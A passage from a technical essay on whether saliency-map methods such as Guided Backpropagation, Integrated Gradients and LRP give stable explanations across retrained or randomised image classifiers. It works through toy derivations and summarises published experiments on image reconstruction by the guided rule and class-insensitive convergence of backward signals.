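Adding up gradients along a path can also make maps more repeatable, because independent errors partly cancel. Woerl and colleagues measured a better signal-to-noise ratio for Integrated Gradients than for the plain gradient in all six combinations of network and dataset. Accumulation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason Integrated Gradients varies more than Guided Backpropagation.

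A simpler effect may contribute to the difference in the standard deviation maps. Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a bright pixel therefore gets a larger standard deviation than a dark one even if their gradients vary equally. In the small example above, the standard deviation for $x_1$ is 2 with Integrated Gradients and 1 with the plain gradient, because $x_1 = 2$. Guided Backpropagation doesn't multiply by this factor. The coefficient of variation cancels it, which is a good reason to prefer that measure to the standard deviation when comparing these two methods.

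### Problems with the coefficient of variation

The preprint's formula for the standard deviation of the maps lacks a square root:

$$E_\sigma = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (E_t - E_\mu)^2.$$

The expression printed for the standard deviation is the variance. This may be only a misprint, since the corresponding formula for the network's predictions correctly has $\sigma^2$ on the left. But if the program followed the printed formula, the coefficient of variation would depend on the scale of the scores. For a pixel with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the correct ratio is 0.5, but the printed formula gives $0.01/0.2 = 0.05$. If every score were ten times larger, the correct ratio would still be 0.5, but the printed formula would give $1/2 = 0.5$, ten times its earlier value. A method could therefore look more certain only because its scores were smaller.

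Even the correct ratio is a poor measure of uncertainty when scores can be positive or negative. If unit B's weight in the second version of the toy network were −1 instead of −5, the plain gradient for $x_1$ would be −1 in one version and 1 in the other, so the mean would be 0 and the coefficient of variation undefined. If the mean were 0.01 with the same standard deviation of 1, the coefficient would be 100. When the mean is negative, the coefficient is too, as in the table above. A colour scale that runs from low to high uncertainty would then show the pixel as unusually certain.

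Dividing by a small mean also gives a high coefficient to pixels that are unimportant to every network. If a background pixel scores 0.001 in one network and −0.0009 in another, both scores are close to zero, but the coefficient is 19. A few such pixels can dominate an average over the image. For two pixels with means of 2 and 0.01 and standard deviations of 1, the coefficients are 0.5 and 100, with an average of about 50. Dividing the overall size of the standard deviation map by the overall size of the mean map gives 0.71 for the same two pixels. This ratio is the inverse of the signal-to-noise ratio that Woerl and colleagues used, and it has the small-mean problem only when the whole mean map is close to zero.

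Researchers often discard the sign of saliency scores before plotting them, which hides the problem. Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 has an undefined coefficient of variation. The absolute values of the same noise have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.60, so their coefficient is 0.76, although the scores still carry no information. A fair comparison has to treat signs the same way for every method, but the preprint doesn't specify how it handles them.

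Normalisation, which rescales a map to a standard range, can also change the result. Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro normalised the heatmaps in the main figures of the workshop version. Dividing each standard deviation map by its own largest value makes a map with standard deviations of (1, 2) look identical to one with (10, 20). A dark map then means that the variation is concentrated in a few pixels, not that there is little of it. Normalising the individual maps before computing their spread turns (1, 3) and (10, 30) into the same map, which removes differences in overall size between networks. This may suit a user who cares only about the ranking of pixels, but it lowers the measured variance.

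### Retrained networks and random passes

Of the four training methods, only the deep ensemble uses separate training runs, so the other three can miss variation that retraining would reveal. The housing example provides some evidence of this, since the disagreement among guided explanations was most noticeable with deep ensembles.

*Effects of Uncertainty on the Quality of Feature Importance Explanations* draws a related distinction between the uncertainty of an explanation for a fixed model and training set, which Slack and colleagues had estimated, and the uncertainty that arises because another model could have served equally well. The second kind matters because engineers sometimes choose between equally accurate models by comparing how sensible their explanations are. A method that produces almost the same map for every model doesn't help them choose.

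The reliability of a measured spread also depends on the number of samples. For roughly Gaussian scores, the standard deviation estimated from $T$ maps has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 35% for five maps and 10% for fifty. Extra dropout passes take little compute, but each extra ensemble member requires another training run, so ensembles tend to be small. The preprint doesn't give $T$ for any of the four methods. A slightly darker standard deviation map for a single image could be within this error, but a large difference over the whole image probably isn't.

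The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of explanation method. *Uncertainty Propagation in XAI* (2025) reports experiments that measured how much explanations varied under small random changes to the input. On Auto MPG, a dataset of car fuel consumption, gradient-based explanations did not vary, probably because the network was a simple one with ReLU units and its gradient stayed constant over small input changes. With a convolutional network on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the variance of gradient-based explanations stayed equally high however small the changes were. Removing the ReLU activation eliminated this plateau. These experiments changed the input rather than retraining the network, but they show that the same family of methods can look perfectly stable on one network and very unstable on another. A ranking obtained with one small VGG-style classifier may therefore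 not hold for larger networks.

Some published uncertainty scores for saliency maps don't require retraining or random passes. *VOICE* (Prabhushankar and AlRegib, 2024) uses a single network and a single image. For each class whose probability exceeds a threshold, it computes a map of why the network chose its prediction over that class, then takes the variance of these maps at each pixel. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, GradCAM highlighted the dog's face, and the uncertainty map emphasised the snout, a feature that other breeds in the dataset share. When enough noise was added for the network to misclassify the image, the explanation and its uncertainty overlapped more. The score measures how the evidence differs between competing classes, so a low value doesn't imply that another training run would produce the same map.

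### The missing plain gradient

Integrated Gradients is a poor control for Guided Backpropagation because it differs in several ways. It averages over a path, multiplies by the difference from a baseline and keeps negative backward signals. If its maps vary more, any of these differences could be the cause.

The plain gradient would have been a better control, and computing it takes only one ordinary backward pass per network. Woerl and colleagues point out that guided gradients differ from plain gradients only in how they treat negative intermediate values, so running both methods on the same ensemble and images would isolate the effect of the guided rule.

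The plain gradients of this classifier may have been fairly stable as well. Woerl and colleagues found that shallower networks have less noisy gradients, and the VGG-style classifier had only three convolutional blocks. But it also had max-pooling, which made gradients noisier in their experiments. If the plain gradient varied as little as the guided one, the low variance would come from the network, and Guided Backpropagation might be much less stable on a deeper one. If the plain gradient varied far more, the guided rule would be the cause, as in the three-unit example.

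## How the guided rule turns random signals into a repeatable picture

Guided Backpropagation can give similar maps for networks that have learned nothing. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) analysed networks with random weights and concluded that the guided rule partly reconstructs the input image instead of marking the pixels that matter to a class. A copy of the image, like an edge detector's output, has low explanation variance whatever the network computes.

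### The simplest case

Take a network with one layer of $N$ hidden ReLU units, all connected to the same small patch of pixels $x$:

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j \, \text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot x).$$

Here $w_j$ is the filter of unit $j$, the list of weights that connect it to the pixels, and $v_j$ is its output weight. The network has no biases, and all the weights are independent samples from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each new draw of the weights gives another untrained network, and many draws form an ensemble.

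On the backward pass, unit $j$ receives the signal $v_j$. At pixel $i$ the plain gradient $G_i$ and the guided map $M_i$ are

$$G_i = \sum_j v_j \, \mathbf{1}(w_j \cdot x > 0) \, w_{ji}, \qquad M_i = \sum_j \max(v_j, 0) \, \mathbf{1}(w_j \cdot x > 0) \, w_{ji}.$$

Both contain the forward gate, $\mathbf{1}(w_j \cdot x > 0)$, which selects filters that resemble the patch. Each filter can be split into a part that points along $x$ and a part at right angles to it. The gate depends only on the part along $x$. The other part is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero. The part along $x$ is a standard normal number that survives only when it is positive, which gives it an average of $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.40. Therefore

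$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(w_j \cdot x > 0) \, w_{ji}\right] = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \cdot \frac{x_i}{\lVert x \rVert}.$$

The surviving filters are individually random, but on average they add up to a copy of the patch.

In the plain gradient this copy disappears again. Each surviving filter is multiplied by $v_j$, which is negative half the time, so the negative copies cancel the positive ones and the mean over random networks is zero. The backward gate of the guided rule removes the negative signals and so prevents the cancellation. What remains, $\max(v_j, 0)$, also averages $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$. Because $v_j$ and $w_j$ are independent, the two averages multiply:

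$$\mathbb{E}[M_i] = \frac{N x_i}{2\pi \lVert x \rVert}.$$

The spread follows from the same gates. Each gate halves the mean square of the quantity it acts on, so one unit's contribution to the guided map has a mean square of ¼. Subtracting the squared mean and adding up the units gives

$$\text{Var}(M_i) = N\left(\frac{1}{4} - \frac{x_i^2}{4\pi^2 \lVert x \rVert^2}\right).$$

For a patch of nine equally bright pixels, $x_i / \lVert x \rVert = 1/3$, and the coefficient of variation is $\sqrt{9\pi^2 - 1}/\sqrt{N}$, or about $9.4/\sqrt{N}$. That is 0.94 with 100 hidden units and 0.30 with 1,000.

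| Nine equal pixels, 1,000 hidden units | Mean at each pixel | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0 | 22.4 | undefined |
| Deconvnet rule | 0 | 22.4 | undefined |
| Guided rule | 53.1 | 15.7 | 0.30 |

The deconvnet rule has no forward gate, so it uses all filters, whether or not they resemble the patch. Those filters average to zero, so the rule fails to copy the patch.

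The guided rule lowers the standard deviation by only about 30%. Its coefficient of variation is low mainly because the rule creates a large mean, and this mean contains only the patch.

### Low variance without learning

Two of these untrained networks, each with 1,000 hidden units, have unrelated plain gradients, with an expected cosine similarity of zero, but their guided maps have a similarity of about 0.92. A network's guided map has a similarity of only about 0.20 to its own plain gradient, so it resembles a different random network's guided map much more than the gradient of the network it is supposed to explain.

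The result also undermines Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's use of a high mean and a low coefficient of variation to identify influential features. In the random network, the coefficient of variation at a pixel with a positive value is roughly $\pi \lVert x \rVert / (x_i \sqrt{N})$, which is lowest where $x_i$ is largest. Their criterion would therefore select the brightest pixels of any patch, for every class and in nearly every sufficiently wide random network.

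Image structure can also enter a map without the backward gate. The gate matters here because the output weights $v_j$ have mixed signs. If every $v_j$ were 1, no signal would be negative and the plain gradient would itself average to a copy of the patch. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a related network, which applies one random 3×3 filter at every position, passes the results through ReLU units and adds them up. Several kinds of saliency map for this network looked like the output of an edge detector. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active, and that pattern is the same throughout a uniform region but changes at an edge.

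### From a patch to a whole image

Nie and colleagues analysed a network with one convolutional layer, which applies each filter to many small overlapping patches of the image, followed by ReLU units and a fully connected layer that produces the class scores. They assumed that there were many filters and that all weights were drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian distribution. Under these assumptions, they derived that the guided map for any class is approximately the input image, while the plain gradient and the deconvnet map are approximately Gaussian noise.

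The copy isn't exact even with infinitely many filters. Each patch contributes its pixel values divided by the patch's length $\lVert x \rVert$, and these overlapping contributions are added together to form the picture. Nie and colleagues obtained the original image by assuming that all patches have the same length. Patch lengths vary in real photographs, so dividing by them evens out brightness. A uniformly dark grey patch and a uniformly light grey one contribute the same values, so the copy preserves local patterns better than overall brightness.

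Their proof gives the same mean as the calculation above, but the appendix overstates the variance. It treats an inactive unit as losing only the part of its filter along the patch, when the gate removes the whole filter. This error would give the wrong coefficient of variation, but it doesn't affect the mean, on which the reconstruction result depends.

### Why small filters help

For $p$ equally bright pixels, the coefficient of variation is about $\pi\sqrt{p/N}$. The number of units needed for a given precision therefore grows in proportion to the number of pixels each unit receives. Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a general bound on how quickly averages converge. They estimated that on the order of a thousand filters, each covering 3×3 pixels in three colours, are enough to bring the error in the average filter below 0.1.

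To test this, they compared two random networks on a 224×224-pixel photograph of a tabby cat. One was convolutional, with 256 filters that each covered 7×7 pixels and moved two pixels at a time. The other was fully connected, with 4,096 hidden units that each received the whole image. The guided map of the convolutional network showed a recognisable cat. Every other combination of network and method gave noise.

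The formula predicts this difference. The fully connected network has 150,528 inputs, counting the three colours, so its coefficient of variation is about 19. A single convolutional patch has 147 inputs, so its coefficient is about 2.4. Each pixel also lies in about 12 overlapping patches with separate output weights, and averaging over these patches reduces the coefficient to about 0.7.

Nie and colleagues attribute the clear picture to the local connections, but the two networks also differed greatly in size. The convolutional network applied 256 filters at every position, which produces about three million hidden units. When they enlarged the fully connected network to 70,000 units and shrank its image to 64×64 pixels, its map still looked worse than that of a convolutional network with 64 filters. By the formula, these two networks should have nearly the same noise per pixel (1.3 and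 1.4). The convolutional picture may have looked clearer partly because it had 12 times as many pixels, which lets a viewer average over neighbouring ones. Local connections may thus help mostly by providing many more hidden units for each pixel.

### Max-pooling and deeper networks

Adding a max-pooling layer to the random convolutional network made the deconvnet map recognisable too. Max-pooling passes the backward signal only to the unit with the largest activation in each neighbourhood. That unit is usually active, so pooling largely replaces the missing forward gate. The replacement is imperfect because pooling also blocks active units that have a stronger neighbour, and some neighbourhoods have no active unit. Nie and colleagues suggest that these mismatches cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

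They then extended the argument to deeper random networks. The backward signals that reach the first hidden layer should still behave like independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, so the earlier calculation should apply again. In a random VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, the guided and deconvnet maps reproduced the fine details of the cat.

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, questioned the independence assumption. After the guided rule acts on one layer, the signal it sends down resembles the activations of the layer below, so the two are no longer independent. They proved that this dependence helps the copying when all filters in a layer have the same length and are at right angles to each other. In that case, a backward signal that matches the activations gives a map at least as close to the input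 as a random signal does.

Zheng and colleagues also showed that the weights of a network with one hidden layer need not be Gaussian, as long as the filters have no preferred direction. In their experiments on random versions of VGG-16, non-Gaussian weights without a preferred direction copied the image about as well as Gaussian ones, while weights drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 did significantly worse. When they applied the guided rule to more and more layers, starting from the output, and used the chain rule for the rest, the cosine similarity between the map and the image increased in both random and trained networks.

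### What changes with training

Trained filters are far from random. Filters in the first convolutional layer often respond to edges, so a patch without edges activates few of them and contributes little to the guided map. Later layers filter out more patterns. Nie and colleagues therefore describe the guided map of a trained network as a partial reconstruction containing only the patches that activate its filters.

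They showed this by loading trained weights into VGG-16 up to a certain layer and leaving all later layers random. As the number of trained convolutional layers grew, more of the background disappeared from the guided map. Using trained rather than random weights in the fully connected layers at the end made almost no difference. In a second experiment, they randomised one layer of a trained network at a time. Randomising the first convolutional layer blurred the map, but it stayed clean when they randomised a layer from the last convolutional group.

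Nie and colleagues also measured how much the maps depended on the class. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they chose two classes at random and computed the distance between their maps. In both random and trained versions of VGG-16, this distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the trained network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed considerably, while the guided map hardly changed. The comparison over 10,000 images is better evidence, because the panda is a single example and its plain gradient map could also have changed because gradients are noisy.

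The theoretical explanation for this insensitivity to class is weaker for trained networks than for random ones. Nie and colleagues picked two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that the histograms of their incoming weights were very similar. From this they inferred that any two units in the layer produce almost the same picture when their signals are propagated back to the image. But a histogram shows only how often each value occurs, not which connection has it. Two long lists of numbers drawn independently from the same Gaussian have nearly identical histograms, yet their cosine similarity is close to zero. The histograms therefore don't establish the conclusion, although the measured distances support it. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later reported results consistent with Nie and colleagues' analysis for a wider group of modified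 rules.

Nie and colleagues conclude that guided maps are in principle unrelated to a network's decisions, while Zheng and colleagues argue that they show which information from the input the network used. The experiments with partly trained networks give some support to the second view, since the learned filters clearly affect which details survive. However, the guided map of a random VGG-16 contains even more detail, although that network has learned nothing about cats. The presence of a detail is therefore poor evidence that a network relied on it, though a missing detail may be more informative because it suggests that the learned filters discarded it.

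### How much of the measured stability this explains

The figure of $9.4/\sqrt{N}$ can't be applied to the classifiers that Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro tested, because those were trained. Zheng and colleagues found that the filters in a trained VGG-16 were more similar to each other, and varied more in length, than those in a random one. The trained network's guided maps also resembled the image less. The size of such differences probably depends on the model. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studied how well image patches can be recovered from a layer's activations and found that the gap between pretrained and random layers varied across models.

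Guided maps could also be stable because of what the networks learn in training. If separately trained networks learn similar edge filters, their guided maps will highlight similar edges, and the agreement will reflect a real similarity between the networks. With Monte Carlo dropout, the shared filters could make the maps agree even if the guided rule had no tendency to copy the image.

The random-network argument shows that the guided rule can produce stable maps on its own, but not how much of the stability in Mulye and Valdenegro-Toro's experiments came from the rule. Repeating their measurement on untrained copies of the same classifier would provide a baseline. If the coefficient of variation were about as low without training, it would be hard to interpret the low values as confidence in anything the networks had learned.

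### A visualisation tool for ReLU networks

Reconstructing parts of the image was close to what Springenberg and colleagues wanted when they invented the rule. They were trying to see what each layer of their network had learned. Units in the lower layers respond to fairly specific patterns, which the deconvnet could display without a photograph. Units in the higher layers respond to many different versions of a pattern, so no single image represents them. The researchers therefore took photographs that strongly activated a unit and reconstructed the parts that had activated it. They noted that the record of which ReLU units were active could replace the missing max-pooling switches.

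For that purpose, the image's strong influence on the result is an advantage. Springenberg and colleagues also published guided pictures for the final layers, which may have encouraged people to read such pictures as explanations of why the network predicted a class.

The rule also depends on the fact that a ReLU's output is never negative. *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) uses this property to prove that, for ReLU units, the guided rule's two conditions are equivalent to the single condition that the product of a unit's activation and its backward signal is positive. A tanh unit, whose output lies between −1 and 1, might have an activation of −0.8 and a backward signal of −2. The product is positive, so the single condition would keep this signal, but the original two conditions would remove it. The two versions produce different maps, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

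The copying mechanism can fail for such units too. The slope of tanh is the same at $w_j \cdot x$ and $-w_j \cdot x$, so filters that resemble the patch and filters that resemble its negative pass equally strong signals. A modified rule that removed negative backward signals but otherwise used the true slope would have an average map of zero over random networks, as with the deconvnet rule above.

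The guided rule acts on ReLU units, and a purely linear network has none. Adebayo and colleagues call the rule undefined for such a network, whereas Nie and colleagues say it reduces to the plain gradient. Anyone who applies Guided Backpropagation to a network without ReLU units therefore has to specify which version of the rule they used, and can't assume it will be as stable as the original.

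## How non-negative backward signals lose the later layers

A backward pass that explains two classes for the same photograph starts from a different output signal for each class and sends it down to the pixels. Sixt and colleagues proved that under some modified backpropagation rules, the difference between the two signals shrinks at every layer, until both classes have practically the same map. Differences between the later layers of retrained networks disappear in the same way. This is another source of stability in modified backpropagation, besides the guided rule's tendency to copy the image.

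### A two-unit example

Suppose that every layer has two units and that the backward pass multiplies the signal by the same matrix at each layer:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Let the starting signal (1, 0) stand for the class "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Their cosine similarity is 0. After one layer the signals are (2, 1) and (1, 2), with a similarity of 0.80. After two layers they are (5, 4) and (4, 5), with a similarity of 0.976. After three they are (14, 13) and (13, 14), with a similarity of 0.997, and a viewer could hardly tell the two maps apart.

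Each starting signal has a common part along (1, 1) and a distinguishing part along (1, −1). The matrix triples the common part at every layer and leaves the distinguishing part unchanged. After $n$ layers, the cosine similarity between the signals is $(9^n - 1)/(9^n + 1)$.

The product of many such matrices approaches rank one, so its columns all approach the same direction. Multiplying any signal by a rank-one matrix gives a vector along that direction, so the starting signal can change only the size and sign of the result. Normalising the map then removes the difference in size.

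A matrix with a negative entry can keep the similarity from changing. For example, $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ turns both signals by the same angle and stretches them equally, so their similarity stays at 0 through any number of layers. But not every matrix with negative entries does this. With $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$ the similarity is −0.80 after one layer and −0.976 after two, so each map approaches the negative of the other.

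### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies most directly to the $z^+$ rule, which several methods use to pass relevance (their name for the backward signal) from one layer to the next:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_k x_k w_{kj}^+} R_j.$$

Here $R_j$ is the relevance of unit $j$ in the upper layer, $x_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ in the lower layer, and $w_{ij}^+$ is the weight between them, with negative weights replaced by zero. Each upper unit divides its relevance among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. None of these shares is negative, so the whole backward pass is a product of non-negative matrices.

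Sixt and colleagues proved that an infinite product of non-negative matrices converges to rank one if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Multiplying by another non-negative matrix gives mixtures of these columns, which stay inside the cone, and under these conditions the cone narrows to a single line.

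Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a family of rules. One version weights positive contributions by $\alpha$ and negative ones by $\beta$, and with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ it is the $z^+$ rule. Some of the other methods that Sixt and colleagues tested fall outside the theorem:

| Method | Does the backward signal converge? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$; Deep Taylor Decomposition; Excitation Backprop | Yes | Theorem and experiments |
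| PatternNet, which replaces weights with patterns estimated from the data | Yes | A separate argument and experiments |
| PatternAttribution, which multiplies weights by those patterns | Yes | Experiments, with partial theoretical support |
| LRP with $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$; deconvnet; Guided Backpropagation; RectGrad, a stricter version of the guided rule | Yes | Experiments |
| LRP using all contributions with their signs; DeepLIFT | No | Analysis and experiments |

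Even for the methods in the first row, the theorem describes a limit that no finite network reaches, so the speed of convergence matters. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with layer sizes like VGG-16's. When the matrices were non-negative and half their entries were zero, their product converged exponentially fast, and after seven multiplications its columns were identical to within rounding error.

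Convolutional layers converge more slowly because each unit passes relevance only to nearby positions. A 1×1 convolution never mixes positions, so signals converge separately at each one. Once the signals have converged, the later layers can still make one region of the map brighter than another, but they can't change which details stand out within a region.

### Measurements on trained networks

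Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with random vectors and measured how similar the resulting signals became in earlier layers. They used 200 validation images for each of three networks: VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small CIFAR-10 classifier with four convolutional and two fully connected layers. The cosine similarity reached at least 0.99 for all methods except DeepLIFT and the signed form of LRP, although LRP with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 4$ converged less strongly on VGG-16. For the $z^+$ rule, the median similarity was above 0.999999 even on the small network.

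In convolutional layers they calculated the similarity separately at each position, which ignores differences in brightness between positions. Their comparison of finished maps includes these differences. For each image they produced one map for the correct class and one for a random class, and compared the two by structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. The maps of the converging methods also barely changed when the researchers randomised the weights of later layers.

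Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found that LRP, applied mostly with the $z^+$ rule, gave almost identical maps for different classes on AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the map for each class highlighted both animals. Gu and colleagues attributed this to the pattern of active ReLU units and the max-pooling switches, which are the same for every class and determine which pixels can receive relevance.

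Sixt and colleagues rejected that explanation, and the two-unit example supports them. With the signed matrix that rotates signals, the signals for both classes pass through the same units, but their maps remain entirely different. The plain gradient also uses the same ReLU pattern for every class, yet it doesn't converge.

This failure is easy to overlook on ordinary benchmarks. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet photographs show one main object, so a map that highlights that object looks right for the predicted class even if the method would highlight it for any class.

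### Why DeepLIFT is an exception

As DeepLIFT passes differences from its reference input backward, it keeps positive and negative relevance separate but lets each contribute to the other. A negative weight turns positive relevance negative and negative relevance positive.

Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange from DeepLIFT to test whether it prevents convergence. In the altered version, positive relevance passed only through positive weights and negative relevance only through negative ones. The positive chain is then a product of non-negative matrices. The negative chain is too when its layers are grouped in pairs, because the product of two non-positive matrices is non-negative. The altered DeepLIFT converged as predicted, and was among the fastest methods to do so. Since only this part of the rule changed, the experiment is strong evidence that the exchange of signs matters for convergence.

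### The guided rule

Guided Backpropagation multiplies signals by the ordinary signed weights between its ReLU gates. The theorem doesn't apply because these weight matrices contain negative entries, which can make the signal negative again before the next ReLU.

The gates can still make signals converge. The table below uses the matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, which kept the two classes at a similarity of 0, but with negative signals set to zero before each multiplication. All units are active in the forward pass.

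| Layers passed | Signal from (1, 0) | Signal from (0, 1) | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 4) | (−2, 4) | 0.45 |
| 3 | (2, 11) | (−4, 8) | 0.80 |
| 4 | (−7, 24) | (−8, 16) | 0.98 |
| 5 | (−24, 48) | (−16, 32) | 1 |

After five layers, the class affects only the size of the signal. With $\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$, however, the similarity under the guided rule stays at −0.80 at every layer. Whether guided signals converge depends on the weights, so the evidence has to come from trained networks.

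Zheng and colleagues found more evidence of this in VGG-16. They started the backward pass from only the largest tenth of a layer's activations, and then from only the smallest tenth of its positive activations. When they started from a high layer, both gave almost the same map as the original under the guided rule, RectGrad and the $z^+$ rule.

They disagree with Sixt and colleagues about why maps survive random weights, which they attribute to each layer's backward signal still lining up with its activations. To test this, they set most of the weights in the top layers to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They present this as evidence against the non-negative-matrix account, which they take to imply that no change to the top layers can affect the map. But the account is narrower than that, because its theorem excludes matrices with zero columns,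 which removing weights can create, and convolutional layers may converge only locally. If the remaining weights send relevance to just a few positions, much of the map could disappear without contradicting the theorem.

### What reaches the map when a network is retrained

The starting signal at any layer contains all the information the backward pass carries from the layers above. If the lower layers turn every starting signal toward the same direction, two networks that differ only in their later layers will have nearly the same map, even if one predicts "cat" and the other "dog". Retrained networks also differ in their early layers, and those differences still affect the map. Explanation variance then measures disagreement about low-level features but not disagreement in the layers that determine the class.

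The omission could be especially large with Monte Carlo dropout. In the small network that Sixt and colleagues used, dropout comes only after the convolutional layers. Random passes through such a network have identical convolutional activations, so a rule that converges in those layers would give very similar maps even if the predictions varied widely.

In *Testing the robustness of attribution methods for convolutional neural networks*, Eitel and Ritter (2019) trained a network ten times to recognise Alzheimer's disease in three-dimensional brain scans, each time from a different random start, and compared the resulting attribution maps. For each network and method, they ranked brain regions by total attribution and counted how many of the top ten regions two networks shared.

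| Average overlap of the top ten regions | Ranked by total | Ranked by average per unit of volume |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 72.6% | 69.0% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 96.6% | 80.6% |
| LRP | 96.8% | 88.4% |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the scan) | 84.6% | 74.2% |

The two modified rules were the most repeatable, as the convergence results would suggest. However, the near-perfect figures for total attribution partly reflect region size, because a completely uniform map would rank regions by volume and get 100%. When Eitel and Ritter corrected for volume, the advantage of Guided Backpropagation over gradient × input fell from 24 to about 12 percentage points. Guided Backpropagation's average maps also differed visibly between networks. Some highlighted the hippocampus, which Alzheimer's disease affects, and others didn't. The experiment doesn't isolate the later layers, so it can't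 show how much of the remaining advantage comes from convergence.

Eitel and Ritter called methods that give similar results across training runs "highly preferable". That recommendation is unsafe if a method's results are similar because they don't depend on the layers in which the networks differ.

### Restoring the difference between classes

The most direct remedy is to propagate negative relevance too. DeepLIFT does this, and so does LRP with large values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but Sixt and colleagues found that these LRP settings gave rather noisy maps. Another approach uses the signed form of LRP in the fully connected layers and the $\alpha$, $\beta$ form in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, this made the maps respond to changes in the later layers, but mainly by making regions brighter or darker. It didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50.

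Gu and colleagues instead subtract a map for all the other classes from the map for the chosen class and set negative results to zero. In the two-unit example, subtracting (13, 14) from (14, 13) gives (1, −1), which becomes (1, 0) and correctly identifies the cat signal. After ten layers the signals would be (29,525, 29,524) and (29,524, 29,525), and the same answer would depend on a difference of about one part in 30,000. Sixt and colleagues therefore object that the subtraction makes the final maps differ without stopping the convergence.

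In the zebra and elephant photographs, the subtraction did separate the animals. Gu and colleagues also covered a small patch around each map's highest-scoring pixel and measured how far the class score fell. On AlexNet the contrastive maps did best. On VGG-16 their drop was 0.38 to 0.39, slightly more than ordinary LRP's 0.37, but Guided Backpropagation did best with 0.45. This test mostly measures whether a method finds the main object, so a method can do well without distinguishing between classes.

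Subtraction can also remove relevant evidence. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks using Softmax Gradient Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2019) gives a small example in which the penalties from two other classes reduce a unit's relevance to zero, and the method then assigns relevance to the wrong input.

A related option is to explain the final probability $p_t$ of class $t$ instead of its raw score $y_t$. The gradient of the probability already contains a comparison:

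$$\frac{\partial p_t}{\partial x} = p_t\left(\frac{\partial y_t}{\partial x} - \sum_c p_c \frac{\partial y_c}{\partial x}\right).$$

The weighted contrast subtracts the gradients of all classes, weighted by their probabilities, so the most probable competing classes count most. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"* (2025) considers this contrast the main value of the method it examined. The review also points out that the original evaluation used only class probabilities, which favours a method designed to explain them.

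Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried gradients of probabilities without good results and made the classes compete for pixels instead. Their method computes gradient × input for every class. A pixel with a positive score for the chosen class stays in the map only if no other class gives it a higher score, and a pixel with a negative score stays only if no other class gives it a lower one. The method sets all other pixels to zero.

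This comparison requires scores on a common scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every class score by the same number. The gradient × input scores for a class therefore add up exactly to its raw score, so Gupta and Arora treat each pixel's score as a vote for that class. For VGG-19, which has biases, they found an approximately linear relationship on a randomly chosen image.

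Randomising any layer of VGG-19 made the competitive map of a bird almost blank, while ordinary gradient × input still showed the bird. The comparison was made by eye, and the competition itself makes a blank map likely. It keeps a pixel only if the chosen class has the highest or lowest score there. If the scores of $k$ classes are random, this happens with probability $2/k$, so with ImageNet's 1,000 classes only about 0.2% of pixels would remain. The blank map shows that the method responds to the weights, but not that it keeps the right pixels when the network is trained.

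Competition also exaggerates small differences. It turns the converged maps, (14, 13) for the cat and (13, 14) for the dog, into (14, 0) and (0, 14). If slight differences between retrained networks change which class wins a pixel, the resulting maps will vary more than the originals. Neither Gupta and Arora nor Gu and colleagues measured this variance.

Maps can be insensitive to the class even when the backward pass follows the chain rule. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped between maps for a network's two most probable classes. Most of the five methods they tested, all GradCAM or similar, failed to distinguish the classes reliably. Sixt and colleagues list GradCAM among the methods whose signals don't converge, so similar maps for two classes don't prove that convergence is the cause. Williamson and colleagues' remedy removes the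 part of the class gradient that points along the average gradient of frequently confused classes. This reduced the overlap, and in most settings, covering the pixels it highlighted still lowered the network's confidence about as much as covering those highlighted by the other methods.

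## Gradient masking inside the network itself

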